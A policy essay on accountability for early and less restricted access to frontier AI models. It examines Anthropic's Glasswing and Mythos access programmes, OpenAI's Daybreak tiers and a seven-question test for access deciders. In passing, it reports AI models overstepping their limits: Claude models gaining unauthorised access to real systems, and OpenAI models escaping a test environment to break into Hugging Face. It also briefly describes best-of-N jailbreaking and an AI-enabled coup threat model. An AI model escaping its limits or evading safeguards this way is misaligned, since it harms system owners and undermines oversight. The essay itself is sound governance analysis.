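# Accountability for early and less restricted access to the most capable AI models

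## What privileged access to an AI model is, and what accountability for it requires

Developers of the most capable AI models often let selected governments, companies and researchers use a new model before the public can, or use a version with fewer protections against misuse. Both are forms of privileged access. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages and shared it with chosen partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), Louise Marie Hurel's commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, recounts that history. The practice drew wide political attention only in April 2026. Anthropic had built a model named Mythos that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and it restricted access to a small group of infrastructure companies under the name Project Glasswing. Just Security's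 *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic made that choice alone and that no regulator could have required or prevented it.

An access decision is a choice to grant, refuse, widen or withdraw privileged access for a named party. The decider is whoever makes that choice, whether a company, an agency or an official, and an access holder is a party that has been given access. Access decisions now affect which hospitals, banks and ministries can find the security flaws in their own systems before an attacker does, so it matters whether anyone can ask the decider for its reasons and respond if those reasons are bad.

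### How access can be privileged

A language model is a large neural network, and its weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and modify it. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Developers of open models publish the weights for download.

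*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes a model from the system that a developer builds around it. Safeguards can sit in either. Training teaches the model itself to refuse certain requests, while filters in the surrounding system scan requests and answers and can block or divert them. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, is an example of a system with such filters. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), its base model was still Mythos, with added layers that passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model. The public and those with privileged access can therefore get very different help from the same weights.

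Privileged access mainly consists of early use and lighter safeguards. Early use gives defenders time to fix weaknesses and testers time to find dangers while the developer can still hold the model back. Lighter safeguards mean that the model refuses or blocks fewer requests in areas such as hacking or biology. Security staff have a legitimate need for this, since a request for a working attack on one's own network looks the same as a request from a criminal. Testers need it too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the safeguards on a released model can hide what it is able to do.

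Privileged access often brings two further advantages. The first is a stronger model than any on general sale, or permission to send far more requests than an ordinary account allows. Volume matters because searching a large body of code takes many requests, and Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. The second is access to the model's internals. Black-box access means sending requests and reading answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens everything, including the ability to retrain the model, which a user can do to remove refusals altogether.

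The form of access also limits what anyone can check later. If the access holder works through an API, the developer can keep a use log, which is a stored record of what the holder did with the model, and can quickly close the account. If the holder has a copy of the weights, the developer needs the holder's cooperation to log use or end access, and once weights are published, the developer cannot recall them.

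Hurel's commentary for RUSI sorts access holders by purpose: governments that want to see and assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and defenders who use it to repair their own systems. Academic researchers are another group. Criteria that suit one group may be useless for another. For example, a hospital's need to defend itself is no evidence that it can judge a model's safety. The developers' own staff get access before any of these groups. In December 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel addressed this head start in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposing that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days.

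### What accountability means

People use "accountability" for almost any good quality in an institution, from openness to honesty. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, proposed a narrower meaning that an observer can test. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body or even a journalist.

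Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability must include consequences, since a relationship with only reports and debate could also be called accountable. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The sanction need not be a fine, and the forum need not impose it. An ombudsman who can only expose a fault and recommend a remedy may still get results, because a parliament or minister can act on the findings.

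Transparency, consultation and control can pass for accountability, but on their own they do not meet this test. Accountability depends on transparency, but publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to examine it. A blog post in which a developer lists its partners and praises the programme, for example, only provides information on the developer's own terms. Accountability in this sense comes after a decision, so consultation beforehand does not count. Control is a broader category, because a government can control a company by ordering it to admit or exclude someone without anyone having to justify anything.

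Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, and the definition fits private companies imperfectly because no chain of delegation runs from voters to a developer's access team. But it allows the actor to be an organisation and the obligation to come from a contract or a voluntary promise. One of Bovens's reasons for wanting accountability, that unchecked power tends to concentrate and invite abuse, also applies to private companies.

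### Watching the user is not checking the decider

An access programme has, or should have, two relationships of this kind. The access holder answers to the decider for how it uses the model, and the decider answers to somebody for its decisions about who gets access. Developers and security specialists have focused mostly on the holder. The protections that Charnock and colleagues collect from other industries include audit trails, automatically expiring accounts, non-disclosure agreements and limits on what each person may see, and all of them constrain the holder.

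Suppose a developer gives a network of twelve hospitals a less restricted version of a model to search its patient-record software for flaws. The developer verifies each engineer's identity, stores every request and answer, and has staff read the suspicious ones. When an engineer uses the model on a supplier's network, the developer suspends the account the same afternoon and demands an explanation. This arrangement fully meets Bovens's test for accountability, with the hospital network as the actor and the developer as the forum.

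Suppose instead that the developer rejects the network in a two-sentence email and admits a competing hospital chain that is a large customer. The refusal may have been sound, for example if the network's security was so poor that thieves could have stolen its login. The programme may also have been full, or the sales department may have influenced the decision. The use log can't show the reason, because it doesn't cover applicants who were never admitted. Only a decision record could, meaning a written account of whom the decider considered, what it chose and why, and nobody in this programme wrote one. The network has no one to appeal to, and no outside body has the right to inspect the file on its application. Monitoring is as good as in the earlier example, but the developer is not accountable to anyone for this choice.

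In a commentary for RUSI, Hurel asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse those denied access have.

### Two ways to decide wrongly

An access decision can go wrong by letting in a party that misuses the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a version of the model that does not refuse requests to help carry out a cyberattack. A decision can also go wrong by keeping out a party with a good claim, or favouring one with a poor claim, because of money, politics, familiarity or carelessness.

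Wrongful refusals are harder to notice than misuse, which may leave a victim and a trail in the use log. If a hospital is wrongly refused access and suffers a break-in months later through a flaw it might have found with the model, nobody will trace the break-in to an unanswered application. A decision-maker that expects blame only for misuse therefore has reason to refuse doubtful applicants and prefer large, familiar ones. Commercial interests can encourage the same choices. Hurel observes that being a "trusted partner", the US government's label for organisations it selects for early access to certain models, may itself be worth money. Secret rules add to insiders' advantage. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, while open-source developers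 had largely missed the preview.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give AI to cyber defenders ahead of attackers, describes a range of policies: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. Promoting access allows more misuse, while denying it wrongly excludes more people. Managed access, which uses identity checks like those banks make on their customers, is meant to reduce both problems. It also requires the most judgements about named applicants, and therefore the most accountability.

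A graver worry is the pattern that many such decisions create. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Soldiers and officials can refuse, which is a check on any would-be ruler, and AI systems that can do their work would weaken that check. If a small group also had exclusive access to systems far better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons design, persuasion or hacking, the rest of society could not match the group and might not notice what it was doing. The gap might widen quickly if the group used its systems to build better ones. One remedy the paper proposes is sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties.

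The argument is about systems more powerful than a tool for finding software flaws, and about groups much smaller than a list of infrastructure companies. It implies that a programme that admits many independent organisations is safer than one in which only a developer's staff and one government office have the model. It therefore counts against restricted release only when a single decision-maker picks all the holders, can drop any of them at will and explains itself to nobody, since the holders then depend on the decision-maker and are poor checks on it. The Stimson Center raises a more immediate version of the same concern, that officials can use access controls to discipline companies that displease them, though it grants that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The concern also extends beyond programmes with outside partners. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and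 policy institute in New York, wants safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

### What checking costs

Review takes time, and a defender's head start is short. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. If that is right, a three-month appeal uses up a third to a half of the period in which early access is useful. This is a serious objection to making the people who decide on access wait for permission. It is a weaker objection to record-keeping and later review, because they can admit a hospital today, write down why in ten minutes, and defend the choice next month.

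Secrecy is a harder problem. An impostor can use a detailed public list of criteria to learn what to forge. A decision record may reveal what a model can do, or which power company still has an unfixed security flaw. These risks justify limiting who reads the record, but not failing to keep one. Bovens's forum can meet in private as long as it can see the record, ask questions and bring about consequences. But the public must then trust the forum, which may come to adopt the decider's outlook after being let in on its secrets.

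Accountability also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may lack staff who know how to run safeguards for outside access, and that those who do know may have no time. Records, appeals and audits would need the same few people. Bovens also warns that overly strict control can turn agencies into bodies obsessed with rules. An access programme run this way would probably refuse anyone whose paperwork was unusual, which is one of the errors that accountability should reduce. It seems more sensible to start modestly. Hurel proposes agreeing on minimum disclosures and published criteria now and leaving formal standards, which are slow to write, for later.

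### Seven questions for any access programme

We can use seven questions to test whether a programme checks whoever decides who gets access, as well as its users. The questions apply equally to older systems that ration dangerous goods or knowledge, such as export licences and security clearances.

1. Who decides? The answer should be a name or an office, and it can be surprisingly hard to get. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had taken over the choice of who may use the newest models, while a White House official told the broadcaster that it does not approve private companies' releases. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands: when a decision passes through several, a forum cannot tell whom to question.

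2. Are the criteria public? Applicants cannot show that they meet a standard they have never read. Publication is feasible at least where the risks are ordinary. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI and found explicit eligibility rules in nine.

3. Is there a decision record? It has to cover refusals as well as grants, or a reviewer will see only the winners and have nothing to compare them with.

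4. Is there a use log? It matters who keeps it and who reads it. Besides catching misuse, it lets a decider learn whether its choices were any good, and seven of the ten programmes in Lavinda's sample reported no measure of use or results at all.

5. Can a refused party appeal? A real appeal goes to someone other than the person who said no, and it needs a stated reason to argue against.

6. When does access end? A sunset is a date or condition on which access lapses unless the decider renews it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for outside researchers come close to having one, since *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes both as tied to single projects, with a new application for more. Six of Lavinda's ten programmes stated no duration. The restriction needs an end date too, because a model that was alarming in April may be unremarkable a year later, and a gate that stays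 up after that protects only the position of those inside.

7. Who outside checks the decider, and with what sanctions? An outside audit is an examination of access decisions by a body that the decider does not control. An auditor whom the decider can dismiss, or who may see the use logs but not the refusals, does not meet the description. Nor is it enough to find fault if no regulator, court, legislature or contract partner will ever act on the finding.

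## Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos models

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in early April 2026, when it had a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it was unwilling to sell to the public. The model is general-purpose, and its skill at hacking came with its skill at programming, because a model that can understand and rewrite complicated software can also find flaws in it. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* reported that the model had already identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic wanted defenders to find such flaws before attackers did.

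Anthropic named eleven outside organisations as launch partners. They were Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chip and networking companies Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so cost was probably not much of a barrier at first.

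Most of the eleven are obvious choices, since a large share of the world's computers depend on their operating systems, cloud services, chips or network equipment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Mythos Preview to participants through their own cloud platforms, which made them Anthropic's distributors as well as its partners. But a list of names can't show how much their business with Anthropic affected their selection.

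### The White House objection

By late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The Trump administration told the company it opposed this, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. The administration was worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency, the main US signals intelligence service, was already using it.

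Anthropic disputed the point about capacity. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was talking to the government about bringing in more parties. Neither report gives figures for capacity or demand, so readers cannot tell who was right.

Any government might properly raise a concern about misuse. The complaint about computing power is more awkward, because the government was protecting its own access to the model against companies that wanted to use it to protect themselves. An official who uses a scarce tool and has a say in who else gets it has a conflict of interest, even if the worry about capacity is sincere.

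Neither report mentions a law that allowed the White House to forbid the expansion, and it may not have needed one. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the White House was considering a way for agencies to use the company's models anyway, so Anthropic had strong reasons to listen. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating by contract creates "a huge amount of power" in the agency that negotiates the contract. She was discussing the Pentagon's dispute, but informal pressure over a list of partners has a similar effect. The 70 organisations had no ruling to contest and may not have known that anyone had objected to their inclusion.

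On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would extend the project to about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number that the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the extension to several weeks of close collaboration with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, and does not mention the White House's objection. The announcement does not show whether the White House changed its mind or secured changes to the list.

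### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic came closest to stating a rule for selection in its June announcement. It wrote that, for each partner, "a successful attack on their codebase could be catastrophic". A codebase is the source code behind a product or service. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and filled gaps in the first group, notably in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code many other organisations run.

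This reasoning favours suppliers of software over its users. If a company that writes hospital software repairs a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits, whereas a single hospital with access to the model mostly protects itself. Favouring suppliers is therefore a sensible way to spread the benefit when few places are available. Anthropic reported that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months. This is good evidence that the model was worth having, but it doesn't show whether other organisations would have made better use of it.

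The description is too loose to serve as a rule for choosing between candidates. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools, and many of them could call an attack on their systems catastrophic. The estimate of 100 million people applies only to "most" partners, so it can't have been a threshold. Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate or what it means for an attack to affect someone, which might include anything from a leaked email address to a week without running water.

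Anthropic also wrote that the model finds flaws faster than people can verify, disclose and patch them, so these steps had become the slow part of security work. That suggests choosing organisations partly for their ability to fix flaws. Anthropic may have done so, but it didn't list this among its reasons.

Both announcements omit much of the information a reviewer would want. Anthropic did not name the 150 new organisations or the 40 or so earlier ones. It also did not disclose how many candidates it had considered, whether it had rejected any, or why it gave one water company access before another. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement does not describe them. A few partners have disclosed their own involvement. FIS, which runs payment and banking systems, mentioned its Glasswing work in a testimonial for another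 Anthropic product.

The risk of pointing attackers to a target may justify keeping some names secret, but not everything Anthropic withheld. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a count of refusals by country and industry.

### From selected partners to open applications

Anthropic released Mythos 5, the next model in the series, to the Glasswing partners as an upgrade on 9 June. It described the deployment as a collaboration with the US government. A US export order led the company to suspend access later that month, and access resumed for a set of US organisations after the government approved. Mythos 5.1 followed at the end of August. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, it was again limited initially to a set of US organisations, which left out the other countries included in the June expansion.

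Mythos 5.2 has been the latest version since 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for access through the Cyber Verification Program and life scientists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. This brought Anthropic's approach closer to OpenAI's, which had admitted security workers more broadly.

An approved applicant uses the same model weights as the public, with safeguards that intervene less. The public Fable 5.1 could already search for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's filters passed some other security tasks to a weaker model, including writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). The difference is modest in ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, version 5.1 scored 55.8% with the public safeguards and 60.9% with the lighter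 ones.

The Cyber Verification Program originally let customers request an adjustment when Anthropic's filters kept blocking their legitimate security work. They applied through a short form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. In October 2026 Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page that sets out the current rules, is far more specific than anything the company published about how it chose Glasswing partners.

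| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
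| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system until it stops working. Anthropic relaxes only the safeguards on hacking for those it approves, so an approved security firm gets no extra help with biology.

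Anthropic requires specific evidence from applicants for Red Team Access. A company's own red team, the staff who play the attacker, must have proof of the company's security programme, such as a current certificate or a scheme that pays people who report flaws and has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. A security firm can cite an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw.

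Smaller firms without those credentials can apply another way. They need a business registration at least one year old, public information about their services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract document or client reference from the past 12 months. This gives small firms a chance at access even if a cautious decision-maker would prefer familiar names. Anthropic warns that meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

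Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test systems of this kind and describe what they cannot do in the tier below. Glasswing partners did not have to do this, because Anthropic moved them into the tier for its current models without reapproval, according to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The programme has published rules, but it therefore includes partners Anthropic chose in the spring for reasons it never published.

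The October version also listed reasons why an organisation might not qualify. Anthropic considered the nature of its work, whether it could verify the organisation's identity, and the risk that someone might divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to give up access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are reasonable concerns, but an applicant can't address them without knowing which one applied. For example, a firm that Anthropic rejected because its government could seize its account wouldn't help its case by sending a better certificate. The version that covers Mythos 5.2 no longer has the list.

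After admitting an organisation, Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw its access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which covers all users, the company may also limit, suspend or terminate access if it only suspects a violation. It can also remove an organisation for using the programme to serve customers without separate approval. Anthropic needs to be able to act quickly because a thief with a stolen login can do a lot of damage in a few hours. But neither document provides for an explanation to the account holder, which Anthropic could give later without delaying a suspension.

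Anthropic has published much less about the Life Sciences Verification Program than about its security programme. It developed the life sciences programme with the US government so that researchers could use Mythos 5.1 for professional research and development. The public version's filters send such requests to other models. The trade publication R&D World described the programme as invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations. Anthropic now invites life scientists to apply, but its announcements for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 do not include tiers, lists of evidence or target decision times like those of the security programme.

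### Who can read the use log

Filters that check one request at a time miss some kinds of misuse. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, a user sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Spies may also spread their work over many sessions that each look innocent. To catch such patterns, Anthropic decided in June 2026 to log everyone's use of Mythos-class models, including users who previously had an arrangement that nothing would be stored.

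Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes how the log works. Anthropic stores each request and answer, and automated systems scan them for signs of harm. By default, no employee can read the stored data. If the systems flag something, a small set of approved reviewers can read it, and a second, tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. For customers who use the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, the retained data is stored on those platforms.

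The second log is a real check on Anthropic's staff. It lets a customer ask why Anthropic looked at its work, but it doesn't help anyone ask why Anthropic admitted that customer. Eligible customers can also add their own audit logs, which show when someone has accessed their data.

Anthropic keeps no use log for some customers. Under zero data retention, an arrangement popular with regulated companies, its systems analyse requests and answers as they pass and then discard them. The early application form for the Cyber Verification Program excluded organisations with this arrangement. Now an organisation with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme for its internal work without retention. Anthropic decides who is eligible. For the public Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company or a cloud provider contacts eligible organisations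 directly, though others can ask to be considered, and Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement.

The exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own case for keeping logs. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argued that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not sufficient, because sophisticated misuse can stretch across many sessions and accounts. By that argument, it is running part of its least restricted service without adequate monitoring. The live filters still apply, and the exempt companies may well be low risks. But granting an exemption is a kind of access decision, and whoever grants one ought to record the reason.

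Anthropic means the exemption to be temporary. Its planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would keep the log in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems would analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins and send any warnings to the customer. The customer's staff would investigate, and no Anthropic employee would need to read the data. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and the current help page for security customers describes it as not yet generally available.

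Anthropic designed this with more than 100 customers, including large banks, which had good reasons for wanting it. A law firm can't let a supplier's staff browse privileged documents, and a bank already employs people with permission to see its confidential data. Those employees are also well placed to notice unusual activity on a colleague's login. However, customers also take on the practical burden. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm will have to use its own staff to handle the alerts.

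The arrangement makes access holders less accountable to the decider. An employer has good reason to investigate an employee who misuses the model, but if the employer itself is responsible, the warning goes to the organisation that should be under investigation. Anthropic's announcement mentions no duty for customers to report their findings or show that they investigated. A bank's regulator might ask, but many access holders have no such regulator. As a modest remedy, customers could tell Anthropic how they resolved each serious alert, without handing over the underlying documents.

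### What a contractor can expose

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. According to The Next Web, this happened on the same day that Anthropic announced the restricted release. Choosing partners carefully did not stop these outsiders, because they had not applied for access.

Vetting usually stops at the organisation that signs the agreement. Large organisations outsource much of their computing to suppliers with their own staff and subcontractors, and the signatory may not know who all of these people are. If 50 organisations have access, people at many more companies may therefore be able to reach the model. This partly supports the White House's worry about misuse, since each new partner may bring in suppliers that neither Anthropic nor the government has examined. However, the incident happened when the programme was at its smallest,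 so this risk is a better argument for inspecting suppliers than for refusing hospitals and water companies.

Anthropic's later rules for security customers deal with part of the problem. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic asks for background checks, accounts on the company's own domain, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. An organisation can't lend its access to outside testers, and the testing firm should apply in its own name. A firm needs separate approval for each service in which it uses the model on behalf of clients. In the managed services that Anthropic allows, clients receive finished work and never send requests to the model themselves.

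For most of these protections, Anthropic relies on applicants to attest that they have the controls in place. Its software can check some settings, such as whether old login keys still work, but it can't check whether a supplier really carried out its background checks. Use logs don't always reveal an intruder either, because they record what an account did and may not show who was using it. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, warnings about stolen logins will go to the customer, so it is more important that the customer knows who its suppliers are.

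### Anthropic's answers to the seven questions

1. Who decides? Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, under some pressure from the White House, and it decides on applications for Defense and Red Team Access. It reviews applications for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", but does not name the agency or explain who prevails if they disagree. A rejected applicant for the most powerful tier would not know whom to question.

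2. Are the criteria public? They largely are for security work, where an applicant can see what evidence to collect. For Glasswing there was only a general description of the partners, and the life sciences programme has even less.

3. Is there a decision record? Applicants can download a copy of their application, which preserves their side of the story. Anthropic emails its decision, so it must keep some record of the outcome, but its published rules contain no promise to write down its reasons or let anyone else read them.

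4. Is there a use log? There is by default, and Anthropic has described who can read it in unusual detail. Thirty days is long enough to catch an attack in progress, but too short for judging access decisions. A reviewer who asked in December how a partner had used the model in July would find most of the evidence gone, and for customers with zero data retention there was never any to find.

5. Can a refused party appeal? It can apply again after seven days. That is quick, and it probably suits a firm that sent the wrong document. But the new application goes back to Anthropic, and the published rules provide neither a separate reviewer nor a right to reasons.

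6. When does access end? The rules for the security programme give no expiry date and require no periodic renewal. The October version promised approved organisations "new models moving forward", so an approval could extend to a stronger model that didn't exist when Anthropic granted it. Technical deadlines do some of the work of a sunset. From 15 December 2026, for instance, organisations with Defense Access must use a login method that resists phishing. The restriction on Mythos has no end date either, although Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It has loosened the public version's filters in the meantime, at its own pace.

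7. Who outside checks the decider, and with what sanctions? Nobody does on a regular basis. The US government can object to a list of partners and takes part in the most sensitive reviews, but it also uses the models, and a body that helps to make a decision is poorly placed to audit it. Anthropic is open to outside scrutiny in other areas. After reporting in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, it planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It has announced nothing similar for its choices about who gets Mythos.

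## OpenAI's identity checks and access tiers for security work

OpenAI began letting security workers apply for fewer restrictions in February 2026, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing two months later. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's classifiers, automated filters that look for signs of suspicious activity, therefore also hindered honest work. The company decided to consider who was making a request as well as what they asked for.

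Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and companies could request access for a whole team. Both then received fewer refusals from OpenAI's existing models. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could only express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI continued to forbid everyone from stealing data, making or deploying malicious software, and testing systems without permission.

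### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

In April OpenAI added higher tiers and a model for them, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the model as a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI offered it first to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted.

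GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how each level of access handled a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The default model refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner to find vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran the exploit and broke into the test machine. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

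OpenAI reorganised the programme in August under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. Daybreak Blue removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model at the time, but the model still refused many requests because of its training. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2% with Blue access. Blue access therefore made almost no difference for this kind of work, but the test did not cover the defensive tasks the tier is meant for.

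The current model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers had used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. OpenAI offered the model to a small group of Red customers and planned to include the rest within weeks. At the end of November, Red customers still needed separate approval to use it.

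### What applicants must show now

| Access | Who can apply | Main checks and controls | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None specific to security work | Usual safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Identity or business verification; a physical security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
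| Daybreak Red | Companies | Separate approval; staff log in through the company's own system | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Approved Red customers | Separate approval; by default, API requests only from listed network addresses | The strongest security model, with fewer refusals |

An individual applying for Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check by Persona, an outside company, and a physical security key. The key's login credential can't be copied, so a thief with only the password can't get in. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, which rules out some researchers regardless of their record. The paid plan is a smaller obstacle. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access and other support for organisations that protect essential services.

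*Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes OpenAI's longer process for companies. Persona verifies the business, and then OpenAI itself checks whether the company is eligible and suitable. After approval, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects. OpenAI suggests that new customers test their access by asking for an exploit for the React flaw from its May demonstration.

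Access holders may use Daybreak only for their own security work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and can't pass it on to customers. Firms that want to sell a service built on these models need to join the separate Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit. Partners can sell a service as well as use the models themselves, so favouritism would be especially valuable to them.

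*OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when someone requests high-risk work, and that OpenAI also monitors the model for rule-breaking. In the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. The company then trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident so that it would stay within the limits a user sets. Vetting users doesn't reduce the risk that the model exceeds those limits, since it could still break into a system that an honest tester never named.

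### Objective criteria or a chosen few

In April, OpenAI argued that its approach was fairer than choosing users by hand. It promised "clear, objective criteria", with identity verification as its main example, and planned to automate more decisions over time. It did not think it was practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's much narrower release of Mythos Preview.

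Published criteria let a rejected applicant argue that it met the standard, and let an outsider ask why a company that fell short got in. Such challenges are hard to make against a hand-picked list, because there is no rule to compare it with. Open applications also help people whom a developer would probably overlook, such as the only maintainer of a small program that thousands of companies use.

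OpenAI is precise mainly about the requirements that are easiest to automate, such as whether a security key has the right certificate, which anyone can look up. When deciding whether to grant access, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A reviewer could use that last criterion to justify choosing a large security vendor over a small one, or the reverse. Anthropic now gives more detail about the evidence a firm needs for its Red Team tier than OpenAI does for Daybreak Red.

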